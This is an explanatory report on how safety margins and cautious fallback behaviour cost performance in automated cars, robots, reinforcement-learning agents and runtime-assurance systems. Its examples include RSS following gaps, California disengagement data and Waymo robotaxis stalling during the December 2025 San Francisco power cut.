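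Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would also increase the gap, from 36.3 to 61.3 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set reasonable limits instead. They also reject the goal of avoiding every collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

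*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, compares the gap RSS requires with a physical limit, which is the gap needed if cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. If both cars in the example can brake at 8 m/s², that limit is zero metres, so the whole RSS gap is safety margin. *ScenePilot* calls this conservatism desirable for safety guarantees on the road but unhelpful for finding difficult test cases.

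### When separate worst cases add up to too much

Suppose both cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one. A designer who takes the worst value for each car separately assumes 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car, and needs a gap of 56.5 metres. But that combination cannot occur if both cars are on the same surface. The required gap is then 26.3 metres when the road is dry and 31.5 metres when it is wet. A gap of 31.5 metres covers both cases, is 25 metres shorter, and allows about 1,970 vehicles an hour instead of 1,170.

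Before ruling out a combination of worst cases, the designer must be sure that it cannot occur. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car braking on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. On such a road, the safety margin should assume the worst case for each car separately.

Braking and steering raise a similar problem, because both use the same tyre grip. If the tyres can produce 8 m/s² in total and a curve requires 4.8, then √(8² − 4.8²) = 6.4 m/s² remains for braking. A filter with separate fixed limits could allow 8 for each, which is unsafe in a curve. It could also limit each to 5.7, which is safe even when the car does both at once but gives up almost a third of the available braking on a straight road. A joint limit on the total avoids both problems, because it allows braking at 8 on a straight road and 6.4 in this curve.

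Some combinations of errors are possible but very unlikely. Suppose four independent errors each have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Allowing three standard deviations for each gives a margin of 12 metres. But the sum of the errors has a standard deviation of only 2 metres, so 6 metres would cover three standard deviations of the total. An absolute filter can ignore impossible combinations, but it can't use the 6-metre margin, because all four errors might still be large at once.

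### Comparisons with human driving

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, argue that RSS can prevent almost all accidents caused by driving decisions without reducing traffic throughput. They contrast it with lower speed limits, which slow everyone down. Cutting the limit from 50 to 30 km/h lengthens journeys by about two thirds. An RSS-based system would brake only when a driver came too close, and would brake gently. But gentle braking requires more distance. A car at 20 m/s that takes one second to build up to a deceleration of 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres more to stop than one that brakes at 6 m/s² immediately.

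Recordings of real traffic offer some support for their view. Althoff and Lösch's *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow* uses 2005 data on 6,101 vehicles on the US Highway 101 motorway and 2,442 on a Los Angeles boulevard. It examines how many of the recorded gaps would have been safe for a driver who takes 2 seconds to brake, and how many for an automated car that takes 0.3 seconds.

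| Gaps too short for safety | Human, 2 s | Automated car, 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Highway 101, normal following | 61% | 1% |
| Highway 101, just after another car merged | 79% | 14% |
| Boulevard, normal following | 52% | 3% |
| Boulevard, just after another car merged | 48% | 11% |

An automated car could therefore have kept most human gaps safely, but this result assumes that all vehicles brake equally hard. A faster response cannot compensate for very cautious braking assumptions. At 20 m/s with a 0.3-second response, the required gap is only 6 metres if both cars brake equally hard. With the same response time and the other RSS values from the example, it is 16.5 metres if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and 34.1 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s².

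Current automated cars seem to keep gaps similar to those of human drivers. Beigi, Li and colleagues fitted a standard car-following model to 59 automated cars, 59 small human-driven vehicles and 59 large ones in *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, a 2026 poster from the US Federal Highway Administration. At 20 m/s, the fitted target gap is 34.2 metres for the automated cars and 32.9 metres for the small human-driven vehicles. The 36.3-metre RSS gap is about 10% longer than the human gap, and the 56.5-metre gap is 72% longer.

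In the poster's traffic simulations, capacity rose with the share of automated cars, even though the automated cars kept slightly longer gaps than small human-driven vehicles. Prompter acceleration and braking may explain the increase. The study measured how the cars drove, not whether their gaps guaranteed safety, so it does not give the cost of an absolute filter.

Engineers can sometimes shorten the RSS gap by removing an unnecessary assumption. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested RSS on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. Their modified rule replaced the rear car's maximum acceleration with its actual acceleration one time step earlier, and added a small gap for stationary cars. It gave higher average speeds and shorter gaps than the original rule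 with both controllers they tried. In most of the near-crashes, the minimum time to collision averaged 1.65 seconds with human drivers and 4.08 seconds with one of these controllers.

In the worked example, a car that is not accelerating would need 28.3 metres instead of 36.3, excluding the stationary gap. That would raise the flow by about 24%. The shorter distance is safe only if the car's software also prevents it from accelerating harder during the response time.

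*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) measured how many safe situations an RSS rule rejects at junctions. The rule accepted 2,296 simulated situations, none of which led to a collision, and rejected 62 that were also safe in simulation, or 2.6% of all the safe situations. Some of the rejected situations might have been safe only because the simulations did not include the other car's worst behaviour.

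### Margin sweeps in safe reinforcement learning

Experiments that vary a margin and report the return at each setting are scarce. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* includes one on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with a speed limit. Its filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state) + ρ.

Here h is the speed limit minus the robot's speed. ρ, which earlier meant a response time, is now a margin for errors in the learned model. A smaller η makes the filter stricter. To hold a steady speed, the robot must stay at least ρ/η below the limit (h ≥ ρ/η). For Walker, ρ was 0.698.

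| η | Required distance below the speed limit | Return | Steps above the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 3,803 | 77.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 2,607 | 37.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | about 26 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 3,405 | 84.5% |

The loss was sudden. At η = 0.7 the filter overrode the agent at 85% of steps, and the agent never learned to walk properly. At η = 0.5 the robot's actuators usually could not meet the filter's condition. The filter was designed to relax the condition when this happened, so the agent ran almost freely and broke the limit more often than with no filter. A strict filter would have had to use a fallback controller instead.

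The two stricter settings had only one random seed each, so chance may explain part of the collapse. None of the filters was absolute in practice, since even the best setting allowed violations at more than a third of steps. A sweep also has to run long enough. After 150,000 of the million training steps, every setting in this experiment looked safe because the robot had not yet learned to move fast.

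A disturbance or model bound can also have a threshold. In the previous section's safe-exploration experiment, assuming a slightly higher rate of change left the agent with almost none of the safe zone.

Methods that limit average cost show a similar trade-off. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) varied a parameter that makes its cost estimates more pessimistic. More pessimism generally reduced violations, but too much pessimism limited the reward. Without any pessimism, the agent never learned to satisfy the constraint on two of the tasks.

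### How an agent freezes

A robot 0.6 metres wide can pass through a 1.4-metre opening with a safety margin of up to 0.4 metres on each side. If the margin is 0.41 metres, the filter blocks the opening, and if there is no other route, the robot earns no further reward.

The average loss over many openings can still grow gradually. If their widths are spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres, the robot can use all of them with a margin of 0.2 metres, 60% with 0.4 metres and 20% with 0.6 metres.

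Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a navigation method for crowds, says it occurs when the robot cannot find enough space between pedestrians and calculates that every velocity towards its goal would cause a collision. The robot then stops or moves back and forth.

An absolute filter always leaves the robot at least one safe action, but that action may be to stand still. The robot can then wait indefinitely without breaking any rule.

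Worst-case predictions make freezing much more likely. If pedestrians can walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s, each could be anywhere within 3 metres of their starting point after 2 seconds. With one person per 5 square metres, an average of nearly six people could reach any given point in that time. A rule that forbade every point someone could reach would leave no path open. It would not even allow the robot to stand still, so designers have to exempt collisions in which a person walks into a stationary robot.

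Better predictions do not fully prevent freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports earlier arguments that a robot can freeze even if it knows every pedestrian's path exactly, unless it also models cooperation. People often step aside for someone who moves towards them, but an absolute filter cannot rely on this because a pedestrian might not step aside.

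Performance can fall well before a robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. The paper therefore counts overcautious movement, such as a self-driving car creeping across a junction, as part of the same problem as freezing.

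### Are wide margins worth their cost?

A wide margin is most justified when the model is poor and a mistake would be serious. Suppose a designer chooses the 36.3-metre gap, but the road lets the rear car brake at only 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car hits the stationary front car at 12.7 m/s (46 km/h), a crash that the 56.5-metre gap would have prevented.

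Extra room can also compensate for other people's mistakes. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a motion planner based on RSS, cites a strategy in which automated cars keep a longer gap and prepare to brake moderately in case a human driver makes an error.

One alternative is a margin that is large enough with high probability. The Walker filter set ρ at the 95th percentile of the model errors in 2,000 test samples, so even under the same conditions, errors would exceed it at about one step in twenty. Its designers calculated that covering every error in a 1,000-step run with 98% probability, for two constraints, would require limiting the chance of an uncovered error to 1 in 100,000 per constraint and step. With 2,000 samples, their method can guarantee this only with an infinite margin. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 samples.

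Even that guarantee assumes that the test samples resemble the states the agent will visit, and they often don't while the agent is learning. The quadrotor researchers had a related problem when they set an error bound below the largest error they had already observed. Koopman and colleagues object more generally that using a "worst case" that is only probably true hides uncertainty inside a supposed proof. A probabilistic margin therefore suits only tasks where rare failures are acceptable.

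A safety margin that changes with conditions can reduce the performance loss and still guarantee safety. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operating conditions into small regions and proving safety separately for each. They calculated safe gaps between two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of half a second. The table shows part of their result for a front car that can brake at 0.7–1.0 g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s², with lane flow added on the assumption that cars are 5 metres long.

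| Assumed braking of the rear car | Gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100.1 m | 860 |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 695.3 m | 130 |

A single margin for all these conditions would have to be 695 metres, even on a dry summer road. With separate regions, the car needs that gap only when it may be on ice. The guarantee then depends on recognising the right region, and the car has to switch margins before conditions change, for example before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather.

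*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice with an AI model that interprets camera images. Every 2 seconds the model classifies the road surface, weather and lighting, and the system converts these classifications into limits on braking, steering and following distance. A conventional controller then drives within those limits. In simulated driving, the system completed every trial and outperformed a conventional controller without this adaptation.

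But the limits are only as reliable as the classification. The model can label a road dry, wet or snowy, but has no label for ice. At 20 m/s, the car also travels 40 metres between classifications. An absolute filter would need a margin wide enough for every plausible reading of the image, which would reduce the gain.

Estimating margins from other drivers' behaviour has a similar weakness. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of nearby vehicles, infers their acceleration and braking limits from their past trajectories. This makes its predictions less conservative, but a driver who has braked gently so far may brake hard later.

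Koopman and colleagues suggest starting with wide margins and narrowing them as evidence accumulates. A new vehicle might stay below 20 km/h in many situations, because at that speed it can stop quickly and a collision is less likely to kill a pedestrian. Engineers could then validate less cautious limits for the most common conditions first, and keep the wide margins for rare conditions where a detailed analysis would not be worth the effort.

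## What do self-driving disengagement data show about the cost of caution?

Disengagement data show very little about how much performance a car loses through caution, because they count the times a test driver takes over from the software, and an overcautious car may give its driver few reasons to take over. Records of stopped robotaxis are more informative. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because the cars were waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross a junction.

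### What California's reports record

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. According to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), this applies to driving under a testing permit, with or without a safety driver on board, but not under a deployment permit, which covers commercial robotaxi service. The reports also exclude simulations, private roads, other states and simpler driver-assistance systems.

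Under the DMV definition quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), a disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. On a strict reading, a takeover by a driver who was merely nervous doesn't count. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for new rules adopted in 2026, the DMV describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Two companies could therefore have treated the same takeover differently, and The Robot Report notes that each company decides for itself what a disengagement is.

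A disengagement is also different from an intervention by a safety filter inside the car's software. If the filter rejects an action and brakes, the car is still driving itself and nobody has to report anything. In effect, the test driver is a second filter around the whole system, and the disengagement rate is that filter's intervention rate.

### The latest figures

Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025. The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4,498,066 miles for the previous year, about an eighth of them without a safety driver.

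The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog has published some of the DMV's 2025 figures for individual companies. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 3,346,708 test miles, and its competitor Zoox reported 1,213,646. Nuro drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles, compared with one every 2,044 miles in 2024.

At its 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025. The actual number was too far above that to be due to chance. Consumer Watchdog treats the increase as a sign of poor technology, but harder routes, new test drivers or a stricter reporting policy could also have produced it.

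The best disengagement rates used to improve quickly. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) reported that Waymo went from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000 in a year. For 2020, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 miles for Waymo and 28,520 for Cruise, then its main rival.

Test miles are now a small and unusual part of Waymo's driving. In February 2026, Waymo said its fleet drove more than four million miles a week across all its cities, more than it reported for a whole year of testing in California. Once a company moves its familiar routes to a deployment permit, the remaining test miles may be mostly new areas, new vehicles and new software. Its disengagement rate could then rise even as its cars improve. The DMV says the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

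### What can a takeover mean?

Suppose a car's test drivers take over ten times in 10,000 miles, eight times because the car was about to do something dangerous and twice because it had stopped needlessly. Engineers then make its filter more cautious, and over the next 10,000 miles the drivers take over three times to prevent danger and seven times because of needless stops. The rate is still one disengagement per 1,000 miles, although the car is now much safer and much more obstructive.

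Other forms of caution do not appear in the disengagement rate. A test driver has no reason to intervene when a car follows others at a needlessly long distance or waits a little too long at every junction.

Disengagement rates also depend on the driver. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that some drivers take over more readily than others, and that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if its software hasn't changed. A company can also tell its drivers to take over early near schools or roadworks, which is sensible but makes its figures look worse.

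### Can the stated causes separate needless stops from real hazards?

Companies have to describe the cause of each disengagement, and several studies have tried to sort these descriptions. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, used language models to extract causes and effects from the reports for 2014 to 2020. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, grouped the 2023 entries with a clustering algorithm, then labelled each group by hand by the factors that led to the disengagements.

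Such methods can show which parts of a system companies blame most often. They can't identify needless takeovers, because a description of what the driver did doesn't reveal what would have happened otherwise. The descriptions are also inconsistent. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) created its own categories because the DMV didn't require standard terms. It matched 41 disengagements to crashes that followed, and found that none resulted from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. Where the reports blamed a reckless road user, the researchers couldn't always tell whether the driver or the car had ended autonomous mode.

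Replaying each takeover in a simulator is a better test because the simulated car can continue without the driver intervening. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* cites simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five of the reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. The other takeovers may still have been needed. Some may have prevented a near miss or a traffic violation, and in others the car may have been blocking the road. The result also depends on how the simulated road users react, and the company was evaluating its own cars.

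Companies collect more detail about disengagements than they have to publish. *Developing IncidentUI* reports that test staff at the chip maker Nvidia fill out a survey after every disengagement, recording the reason, the car's position, and how comfortable its steering and braking were. Companies could combine such records with simulated replays to distinguish dangerous behaviour from the merely irritating.

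### The new reporting rules

California's DMV has decided to stop collecting disengagement reports because, it says, they did not provide "meaningful safety insights". It announced the change in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* on 28 April 2026, and the new rules take effect in stages. The replacement measures include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. What a company must report depends partly on its type of permit, as the law firm Covington (2026) explains.

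Companies will have to report a takeover only if it follows a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This should give a clearer picture of faults, but it removes most evidence of overcaution. For example, if working software stops for a harmless plastic bag and the test driver takes over, the company won't have to report it because nothing malfunctioned.

The hard-braking measure could make cautious cars look better. As the DMV described it in February 2026, an event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, loses at least 3 m/s, and is on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A perfect filter, which waits until the last safe moment and then brakes fully, could trigger reports regularly. A filter that starts early and brakes at 2.5 m/s² would never trigger one, however often it slowed the car unnecessarily. The measure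 also counts braking for a phantom obstacle the same as braking for a child in the road, and it applies only to testing.

Immobilisations are the most useful of the new measures for studying caution. Companies must report them for driverless cars in commercial service as well as in testing, so the data include the commercial driving that the disengagement reports left out.

### Unplanned stops and requests for help

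A driverless car has no test driver to take over, so its failures to make progress appear as stops. San Francisco's transit agency began improving its records of these stops in 2022. Jalopnik's *Watch What Happens When A Self-Driving Car Clogs Up San Francisco Streets* summarises logs that the magazine WIRED obtained, which include 12 reports from between September 2022 and early March 2023. The incidents delayed passengers on Muni, the city's public transport system, by at least 83 minutes in total.

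Complaints rose after Waymo removed the safety monitors from its taxis in June 2024, and the agency created a category called "Driverless Car Incidents". Futurism reports that the agency's calls to Waymo to resolve these incidents have since averaged about 20 minutes. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that these burdens have to be acknowledged even if the benefits of robotaxis outweigh them.

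The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, added stops to its reporting requirements in 2024. A "stoppage event" is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Shorter stops don't count, even a 90-second wait at a green light that holds up the drivers behind. Waymo objected that nobody can be sure the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The objection is reasonable, and it applies to all such counts.

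Many stops begin when a car requests remote help. Remote staff usually answer questions, such as whether a road is closed, rather than steer or brake, and the car's software determines how to use the answer. The trucking company Aurora told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so, which is in effect a safety filter on human advice.

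How often cars request remote help would be a good measure of their caution. In 2026 the senator's office asked seven companies for this figure, and all seven refused to give it, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In its letter, the office also asked what share of these sessions produced an input that changed how the vehicle drove. That share would roughly show how much of the caution was useful. If remote staff confirmed the car's own plan 99 times out of 100, the car was requesting help far more often than necessary, although the one remaining answer might still have prevented a crash.

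Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on the number of remote assistance sessions per ride. About 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, and the fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If each session took one minute and the assistants were never idle, they could handle about 706,000 sessions a week, or fewer than two per ride. The true number is presumably much lower.

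Asking a person does not guarantee safety either. The Markey report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for a reply. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said it had introduced these checks in its early days out of "an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them,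 and some cars stood still at junctions.

Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission in January that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car later continued by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the rest.

The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency, known as SFMTA, found 42 separate reports of incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount, because staff were busy with the emergency. The two accounts together give this sequence:

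| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
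| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports |

In seven of the incidents, stopped cars blocked Muni vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold.

### Did a cautious default fail at scale?

The evidence mostly supports this explanation. The same cars handled dark signals without notable trouble in the early afternoon, according to Waymo, and the delays grew when too many of them requested help at once. Waiting for confirmation works like a fallback controller, because the car rejects the action of crossing the junction and stands still instead. This loses little time for a single car on an ordinary day, but every car relied on the same pool of staff, and the power cut made them all need help at the same time.

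A simplified calculation shows how a confirmation rule that causes little delay in normal conditions can suddenly stop most of a fleet when traffic signals fail. Suppose all 70 remote assistants served the 829 cars, each answer took one minute, and a moving car met a dark signal every two minutes. If cars asked for confirmation at one signal in ten, they would send about 41 requests a minute, and the staff could keep up. If they asked at every second signal, they would initially send 207 a minute, about three times as many as the staff could answer. The queue would grow until only 280 cars were moving and the other 549 were stopped in the road, each waiting about eight minutes for an answer. Only the numbers of staff and cars are real; the other inputs are assumptions, and the staffing figure dates from two months after the power cut.

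The backlog can't explain every stop. Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. Without the number of stops on a normal day, nobody can say how many the power cut added. The car that blocked firefighters did so at 2:20 p.m., hours before the surge in requests.

The figures also don't show how many of the waits were needless. A car that stopped and then drove on by itself may have received permission to do what it had already planned, or useful advice to wait. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that, at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars each remote assistant had to cover. According to the authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

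The stops also made one another worse, because some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. The commentary argued that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent. Safety filters usually make the same simplification, checking whether a stationary car is safe from collisions but not how it affects the traffic behind it.

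Stopping is a safe fallback only if collisions are the only events in the failure set. California's 2026 rules effectively enlarge that set. Local officials can now declare an emergency zone electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of the message. Companies must also answer first responders within 30 seconds. A car inside such a zone can no longer comply by stopping, so its software needs a fallback that can drive out. Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

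### How do these costs compare with the safety benefit?

Waymo's crash record is the main argument for accepting some obstruction. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault. SFist (2026), in an article otherwise critical of robotaxis, notes that the company's data show its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries.

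Serious crashes are the most useful for comparing Waymo's vehicles with human drivers. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has to report to federal regulators, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. The company says there is no reliable human benchmark for such minor contacts.

California's crash records are less complete. The Frisc found that Waymo's reports to the DMV did not include a six-car pile-up that killed a man in January 2025 or a collision that injured a cyclist the next month. Waymo's comparison uses federal reports, so these gaps don't necessarily affect it.

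The crash comparison covers the whole driving system, and caution is only one part of it. Robotaxis also react quickly and never drive drunk or look at a phone. To find out how much the extra caution improves safety, an operator would have to compare crash rates before and after making its cars more assertive, with the routes and the rest of the software unchanged. If the crash rate stayed the same, the extra caution had reduced performance without making the cars safer.

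Crash rates also leave out harm that stopped cars do to others. The 40-minute delay to an ambulance could matter more to a patient than a minor collision, but it counts as neither a crash nor an injury. And stopping can contribute to crashes. The injured cyclist's lawsuit alleges that one of the two Waymo cars involved had pulled over in the bike lane.

### Making the cars more assertive

After the power cut, Waymo announced an update that would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". By the end of January 2026, it had added a system that marked a region as blacked out, so that cars there needed fewer confirmations, and an alert for sudden increases in requests.

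This kind of information can make a car less cautious without a matching increase in risk. Suppose one traffic signal in 20,000 is dark on a normal day, and a car mistakes a working signal for a dark one once in 10,000 times. When the car detects a dark signal, it is right only a third of the time, so asking a person makes sense. In a blackout where a third of the signals are dark, the same detection is right more than 99.9% of the time. An absolute filter still could not rely on the detection alone, because it would sometimes be wrong.

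It is hard to tell how well the update worked, because any later outage would differ in size and timing. Waymo's cars have since caused other disruptions. On 4 July 2026, some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). In November, several stalled on flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Running out of charge has little to do with a cautious filter, and stopping may have been correct on the flooded streets, where the water was up to three feet deep in places.

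The most serious problems of 2026 came from too little caution. In May, Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places after a passenger said a car had driven through an active work zone. Service resumed, but on 11 November the DMV banned the company's cars from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the company then stopped using freeways in all its markets.

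None of these reports links the freeway incidents to the update for dark signals, and a change meant for power cuts is unlikely to have caused them. The reports do show that one fleet can be too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others. Widening every safety margin would have kept more cars waiting at dark junctions, and might not have kept any out of the work zones if the software didn't recognise the closures.

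The freeway ban is a very wide safety margin because it rules out every freeway trip to prevent a few dangerous ones. A 20-kilometre journey takes 12 minutes on a freeway at 100 km/h and 30 minutes on city streets at 40 km/h.

On 20 November Waymo issued a recall, as a software update, for problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that officers often direct traffic during an outage. Police had done so in San Francisco the previous December, so a car that crosses junctions with no working lights more decisively also has to detect an officer's signal to stop.

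## What do runtime-assurance systems in aircraft and robots give up?

Runtime assurance reduces performance only slightly when the fallback controller seldom takes over and soon returns control. In 104 hours of simulated drone flights, the capable but unverified controller had control more than 96% of the time. On one demanding route, though, the same kind of protection made a drone 40% slower. The US Air Force's ground-collision system for fighter jets gives up some protection to avoid needless interruptions, which would lead pilots to switch it off.

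### Taking over and handing back

An RTA system needs a monitor, a fallback controller, a rule for switching to the fallback, and a rule for returning control to the main controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control until someone re-enabled the main controller. Newer designs hand control back automatically.

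Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, give exact rules for both switches. The monitor runs every Δ seconds:

1. If the capable controller is in charge, the monitor switches to the fallback when any possible actions could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ.
2. If the fallback is in charge, the monitor hands control back once the system is in a smaller region, from which no actions could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ.

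The monitor looks two intervals ahead because the next check is one interval away and the fallback may need another interval to start acting. It also accounts for every action the capable controller might take.

This caution moves the takeover point further from danger. Suppose a car is driving at a wall at 10 m/s and its agent could accelerate at 2 m/s². A perfect filter would take over only when the car was about 10 metres from the wall.

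| Time between checks | Fallback's braking | Fallback takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 12.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 25.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 2.5 m/s² | 23.7 m |

Slow checks and a weak fallback each nearly double the distance. Returning control to the agent slowly also loses time. Suppose a pedestrian moves away one second after the car starts braking at 5 m/s², and the agent accelerates at 2 m/s² once it regains control. The car loses 0.9 seconds if the agent regains control as soon as the pedestrian moves, and 3.5 seconds if the fallback keeps control until the car has stopped.

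Returning control to the main controller too early causes chatter, which is rapid switching between it and the fallback. Phan and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this. The monitor can simulate the main controller and return control only if another takeover would not soon follow, or it can wait until the system is well clear of the switching boundary. They used the second rule on a simulated rover. At top speed, the fallback took over if the rover would be within 0.41 metres of an obstacle after the next step, and it kept control until the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

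### Experiments on drones, rovers and power grids

Desai and colleagues timed a drone flying between four points. It took 10 seconds with the unsafe controller alone, 14 with runtime assurance and 24 with the fallback alone. If each controller kept its usual pace, the fallback flew only 29% of the route but took about half the flight time. Each takeover therefore adds more flight time when the fallback is slow.

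The 104 hours of simulation covered about 1,500 kilometres between random points. The fallback controllers took control 109 times, about once an hour. They were active for less than 4% of the time, so the average takeover lasted at most 2.3 minutes.

The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer ran the fallback too late after the monitor had triggered the switch. If the 109 takeovers do not include these failures, the fallback came too late in about a quarter of emergencies. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. Without one, the monitor would have to switch early enough to cover the longest possible delay. The 96% figure was therefore measured with a safety margin that was too small for the drone's computer.

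Phan and colleagues' rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps in total, an average of 15.6 seconds in each of those runs. A typical run without a fallback lasted about 14 seconds. The fallback was slow because it stopped the rover, turned it in a random safe direction and drove until it was clear of obstacles, without steering towards the target. But it probably controlled the rover for only about 5% of the total time, because it didn't take over in most runs.

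A monitor with an accurate model can switch to the fallback controller very late. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applied runtime assurance to a neural network that regulated the voltage from solar panels in a simulated power grid. To test the monitor, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed its limit at 130.2 steps, and the fallback needed some of that time to act. The neural network reached the target voltage faster than the fallback and held it more closely, so switching early would have lost some of that performance.

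In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) ran four filters with the same aggressive controller. All four kept the spacecraft within its speed limits, but their computing times differed greatly.

| Filter | Relative computing time |
|---|---|
| Switching, with a formula for the safe set | 1 |
| Barrier, with a formula for the safe set | 3.25 |
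| Switching, with a simulated fallback | 11.3 |
| Barrier, with a simulated fallback | 13.3 |

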